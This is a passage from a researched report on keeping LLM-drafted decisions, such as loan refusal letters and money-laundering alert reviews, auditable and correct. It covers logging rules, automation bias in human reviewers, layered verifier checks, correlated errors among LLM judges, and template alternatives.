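Two gaps will remain after that. First, the high-risk category covers systems that assess creditworthiness, so a language model that only writes the letter after the decision may fall outside it unless it is part of the same system. Second, Article 12 doesn't give the applicant access to the logs. Authorities can request them, but she has to rely on her rights to an explanation and to her own data.

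#### Canada

Canada's federal regulator of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has set a wider scope than the American agencies. Its Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and expressly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, and document and monitor them. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) describes this as a deadline to prove how AI makes decisions. Nobody can yet do that fully for a large language model, but institutions can keep an inventory and good documentation, which would help an examiner reconstruct a decision.

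### How well people use the records

All these rules assume that somebody will read the records critically, but the evidence on reviewers is discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. The study tested ratings of images, so the figures don't transfer to letters, but the readers were professionals doing their usual kind of work.

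Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI assistant's answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found this effect when people used an assistant to judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Citations may have a similar effect. In the audit of four search engines by Liu and colleagues, the engines whose answers people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Four engines are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to judge a letter by how well sourced it looks.

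Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have also questioned human review as a control and put more weight on overall accountability. The OCC's framework still includes human review. Morrison Foerster summarises the framework as distinguishing a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene.

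Catching errors in practice is the hard part for an employee who reviews refusal letters. If 1% of the letters are wrong, the employee will review about 99 good ones for every bad one, and will soon expect the next letter to be good.

A lender can test how often its reviewers miss errors by planting letters with known errors among the drafts, with a safeguard against posting them. If it plants 50 and the reviewers catch 30, they have missed 40%, though with so few letters the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The lender can also have reviewers choose the main reason from the scoring record before they see the letter, so that they can't defer to the draft. This takes longer, so a lender might do it only for a random sample of letters.

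### Records without scrutiny

One objection is that auditability will mostly produce paperwork. A bank can buy logging software, require a click before each letter goes out and show an examiner millions of tidy entries, while the letters still give false reasons. Human approval can make matters worse by lending authority to a bad system. Green (2022) made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* after examining 41 such policies. In a footnote to its own framework, the OCC says that AI helped prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. A reader cannot tell from this what the human checked or changed.

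More detailed logs are one possible response. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. It proposes a minimum record of those interactions. Its reading of the law is debatable, since Article 12 requires automatic records of events and contains little about what people do. But the paper is right about the gap, because an entry reading "approved, 10:29" does not show whether the manager opened the scoring record. A bank could add a field for that, but managers could tick it without looking, so extra fields alone do not answer the objection.

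The better reply is that records make scrutiny possible later, even if nobody reads most of them, and that checking a small sample can reveal a common error. Suppose 5% of a lender's letters give the wrong reason. An examiner who picks 60 letters at random and compares each with its scoring record has about a 95% chance ($1-0.95^{60}$) of finding at least one, without reading 100,000 logs. But she has to choose the letters herself and compare them with the scored factors, because a check that every letter has an approval would find nothing wrong. In the liver-disease study, nobody may have looked at the archived files for some time, but where they survived, Tokatlı could find the flaws and correct the published claims.

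This reply fails if the person who finds the error can't get anything changed. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes what is needed as "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Bank employees can fill this role, so it doesn't replace an outsider. The guidance also leaves out generative AI, but a bank can still give the same powers to whoever reviews its refusal letters.

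## What the controls achieve together

A lender that uses all the controls could run them on the refusal letter in this order:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | Software fetches the application, credit report, current policy and scoring record |
| Draft | The model fills in named fields and cites a source for each claim |
| Check support | A checker finds no source for the employment rule and rejects it |
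| Check values and rules | Code finds the wrong ratio, the wrong number of late payments and a reason that does not match the scoring record |
| Repair or escalate | The model corrects the errors, and an employee finds out about the applicant's savings |
| Record | Software stores the sources, drafts, check results and edits, and signs the record |
| Release | Software posts the exact version that passed |

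Some of this order is flexible. Code can compare figures in milliseconds, so a lender might do that before the slower support check. But a repaired letter has to go through all the checks again, because a model that corrects the ratio may also change another sentence. Logging has to start at retrieval, or the record will lack the rejected drafts.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) recommends a different response to each kind of failure. If the output has the wrong format, the software states the problem and asks the model again, up to a fixed limit. If a claim has no source, the software rejects it. If information is missing, the answer stays "unknown". If the call to the model fails, the software must not treat the failure as a verdict. The paper describes one system that recorded a "yes" whenever it could not reach its judge model.

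### Money-laundering alerts

Torres and colleagues tested a system with most of these steps. Banks use monitoring software that raises an alert when a customer's transactions look suspicious. An analyst then dismisses the alert, keeps watching the customer or escalates the case for investigation. In the study, a language model recommended one of these actions and wrote the reasons.

The software first retrieves policy passages, the customer's profile, the cause of the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. Each item has an identifier, which the model must cite. The model must also list evidence against its recommendation and any missing information. A verifier then checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates in the model's output match them, and returns any errors for correction.

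The full system adds tests that change the facts given to the model. For example, the software removes a link to a high-risk business and checks whether the recommendation changes. It can also delete a cited item and run the model again.

Most of the data came from SynthAML, a public collection of 20,000 artificial alerts and 16 million artificial transactions modelled on a Danish bank's records. The researchers tested the systems on the latest 20% of alerts.

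| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited items that exist | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Invented policy | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Wrong numbers or dates | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Faithfulness under evidence removal | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Precision of escalations | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Recall of escalations | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

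Retrieval accounts for most of the gain in evidence support and most of the fall in invented policy. Invented policy fell to about a third of its original level. This is a smaller drop than the tenfold one in hallucinated answers on the oral cancer guideline, but the two studies counted different things. Testing with changed facts mattered more than retrieval for faithfulness, which measures whether the model stops citing a deleted item and adjusts its reasons or recommendation as expected. The gain in faithfulness is less surprising, because the full system uses the same kind of test that produces the score.

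The evidence support figure needs the most caution because it is only the share of sentences whose cited evidence contains the same names and numbers. A letter giving the loan applicant an income of 2,350 and debt payments of 5,000 would count as fully supported, because both numbers are in her file. Torres and colleagues also define a rate of assertions absent from all cited evidence, which would be closer to a rate of unsupported claims, but they leave it out of their results table.

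The verifier's own effect is unknown because the paper describes it as checking every version that used a language model. That description is also hard to reconcile with the model-only version's score of 0.62, which should not occur if the verifier rejects citations to missing items, unless many repairs failed. The model-only version also had no retrieved items to cite and had never seen the policy collection, so it was bound to do badly on both measures.

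The paper does not explain how changing the facts made the recommendations and figures more accurate. It describes changing them mainly to select "what if" conditions to show the analyst. It also does not name its language models or give confidence intervals.

Finally, the alerts were artificial and the researchers wrote the policy documents for the test. A real bank's policies are likely to be longer and contain exceptions and outdated passages. The test also did not include analysts using the system, a gap that *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes as common.

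*StocksTalk* (2026) tests each control separately, though in a setting with much lower stakes, a voice assistant that turns requests about shares into database queries. On 150 requests, removing retrieval lowered the accuracy of the extracted search conditions from 91.2% to 74.3%. Removing constrained decoding lowered the share of queries that would run from 97.5% to 79.2%. Removing the validation layer lowered logical consistency from 93.8% to 71.4%, but the other two scores fell by less than one point. In this system, the remaining controls did not fully make up for the one removed.

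### Damage reports on medical devices

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) tested their system, HAIMEDA, in real professional work. They built it with a sworn expert witness in Germany who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. His duty of confidentiality prevents him from sending case files to an outside service, so HAIMEDA runs a small language model on local hardware.

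Before the model writes a chapter, logical rules check whether the input contains enough information. A chapter describing the damage might require the device's category, plus either its type and serial number or the party involved and a description of the damage. A lender could use the same kind of rule to block drafting until the scoring record is present.

After drafting, the software compares the chapter with its sources to find invented and missing content. It matches dates, numbers and identifiers by pattern, and recognises 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. It also calculates how similar whole statements are to the source text in wording and meaning.

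| Content | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The researchers tested each method in 100 runs, using errors they had planted. They also included correct statements but do not report how often the system flagged them, so these rates alone don't show how accurate HAIMEDA is.

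The input check took less than 20 milliseconds, and checking the statements in a chapter took 16.6 seconds on average. The expert completed three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. The system reduced his total time by 30%. Writing took half as long and document research took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. The trial was small, and its only participant had helped to design the system. Sigloch and Benzmüller did not remove individual controls to measure their effects, or test whether the expert trusted the drafts too much.

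### Formal argument checks

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes that text should enter an official record only after passing formal checks. The model drafts a graph that links claims to rules, evidence and assumptions. Ordinary software then admits the graph if it meets five conditions:

- Every claim links to evidence, or has the label "assumption" and goes to a person for approval.
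- All the evidence comes from permitted sources.
- The graph includes every step that the procedure requires.
- No claims directly contradict each other.
- The record identifies the model, prompt, retrieved sources and human edits behind each generated item.

If the graph fails, the software lists the violations and prompts for a repair. In the loan case, the lender could make the savings exception a required step. The model would find no evidence about the applicant's savings, so any claim about them would go to an employee as an assumption.

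Moghaddam supports the proposal with properties of the design and worked examples, but has not tested it in an experiment. The paper's main stated guarantee is that unsupported claims cannot enter the record, but the conditions it lists require only a link to permitted evidence, which may not support the claim. The invented employment rule could pass with a link to the policy section on proof of employment. A support checker would help, but the guarantee would then depend on the checker's accuracy.

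### How many errors get through

Suppose a lender drafts 1,000 letters and 100 of them contain a serious error. One check catches 80% of the errors, and a second catches half of those that remain. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares of errors that each check misses, and the checks fail independently, the number that pass is

$$100\times m_1\times m_2=100\times 0.2\times 0.5=10$$

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that miss rates multiply in this way only if the checks fail independently. If the second check also misses every error that the first misses, all 20 pass. The second check may catch 50 of the 100 errors when tested alone, but all 50 are among the 80 that the first catches. A lender therefore has to test the second check on the errors that the first one misses.

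False alarms add to the employees' review work. If the checks together wrongly flag 10% of the 900 good letters, employees have to review 90 good letters along with the 90 bad ones. If only ten of the 1,000 letters had contained an error, employees would have to review 99 good letters and nine bad ones at the same rates.

If employees overlook the error in 40% of the 90 bad letters, another 36 errors go out, for a total of 46. Employees missed most of these errors after a check had caught them, so telling the employee which claim failed, and why, may prevent more errors than a third automatic check would.

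This calculation assumes that either check can stop a letter. *Conflicted Records* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) used the same rule with two models that screened short factual answers. The rule wrongly flagged 24 of 50 correct answers, and the repair process then turned 13 of those into vague hedges. Both models had objected to only two of the 24, so requiring both to object would have removed about 92% of the false alarms, but 22% of the invented answers would have passed. Amazon's policy checker has a similar trade-off between soundness and recall.

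### Checks that fail together

Independent errors are a poor assumption when language models check each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges each have an error rate $p$, and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

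$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Two judges that each err on 8% of items would both be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges built from five weaker models had an average error correlation of 0.206. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

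$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.206}\approx 3.5$$

This figure describes how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, and its best single judge beat the whole panel.

Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that following a cheaper, specialised judge with a language model also gained little, because the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such judge.

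Human programmers also make correlated errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) argues that code that compares a value with its source is less likely to repeat a language model's mistakes. Handschuh and colleagues cite results from a hackathon entry that combined a small language model with code checks and tested them on 500 artificial invoices, 300 of which should not have been paid. The model alone paid 178 of the 300, and the code checks alone paid 89. When either could stop a payment, the system paid none of them. If their errors were independent, the system would have paid about 53, so the model and the code must have failed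 largely on different invoices. The combined system also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone.

An earlier blind run, done before the team added more checks, is probably a fairer test. In that run, the combined system paid 29 of 600 bad invoices, compared with about 98 expected under independence. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's files and did not rerun the test.

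Even very different checks will all miss an error if they lack the document needed to detect it. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, notes that a verifier cannot correct a claim when the necessary evidence is missing from the collection. In the loan case, the missing evidence is the scoring record. If 15 of the 100 faulty letters each contain an error that only this record would reveal, at least 15 errors will pass, however good the checks are at finding wrong figures.

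### Delay and cost

*SoK* estimates that a separate verification stage roughly doubles the time needed to produce an answer, because the model has to finish its draft before verification can start. The delay would be a nuisance in a live conversation, but it matters little for a refusal letter, which a lender has 30 days to send.

Staff time costs more than automated processing. In one simple document review, Handschuh and colleagues measured a cost of 0.72 cents per case for a model combined with rules. At that price, processing 1,000 letters would cost about $7. If employees spent ten minutes on each of the 180 flagged letters, they would need 30 hours.

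The model alone cost 0.28 cents in that review, took a third of the time and was right in all 12 runs, so the rules did not improve its accuracy. They helped more in long question-and-answer procedures. The combined system was right in all 770 of its runs, which ranged from 4 to 96 questions. A model applying the rules by itself was not measurably worse in procedures of up to 48 questions, but with 96 questions it reached the right decision in 31 of 60 runs.

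Torres and colleagues suggest using their full system only for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts, and limiting it to one or two changed facts per alert. A lender can skip fewer checks, because every refused applicant is entitled to accurate reasons. It could check the sources and figures in every letter but rerun the model with changed facts only for a sample.

### Templates and rule engines

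Ordinary software can produce the refusal letter without a language model. It can take the main factor from the scoring record and insert it into a fixed sentence: "We refused your application mainly because of the length of your credit history." This sentence gives the reason that Regulation B requires. A fixed template also prevents the letter from including an invented employment rule, and no second model has to check the wording.

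Templates can still be badly written. *DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025) includes a fixed refusal message that gives the reason as "either insufficient income or credit score". An applicant who receives it cannot tell which reason applied to her, so the message would probably not be specific enough for Regulation B.

A template also has to name the real factor behind a decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that it could otherwise conceal discrimination. Leaving out a principal reason can also harm the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that an applicant who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again.

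The main drawbacks of templates are that they take work to maintain and cover new situations poorly, according to *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (2025). A lender with 30 scored factors can write and review 30 sentences, but an expert describing damage to a medical device would need far too many to write and review in advance.

A rule engine can make the decision as well as supply the text, but someone has to write the rules. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) examined 95 rule sets that run the government portal Omgevingsloket. Versions drafted by language models gave the same outcomes as the originals only 51–53% of the time on average. In the best runs, half of the drafted versions matched the originals at least 90% of the time.

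Handschuh and colleagues describe a compromise in which the model chooses from numbered passages, or writes the words around a gap, and ordinary software inserts the exact passage or value. They cite a hackathon test of a related method on 120 emergency alerts. When a small model filled fixed slots, 99% of the alerts contained the official hazard term and all the facts word for word, compared with 45% when it translated freely. The model can still choose an irrelevant passage, but it cannot change its wording. A lender could use this method to answer applicants' questions about a refusal, which are too varied for templates, and still use a template for the refusal letter itself.
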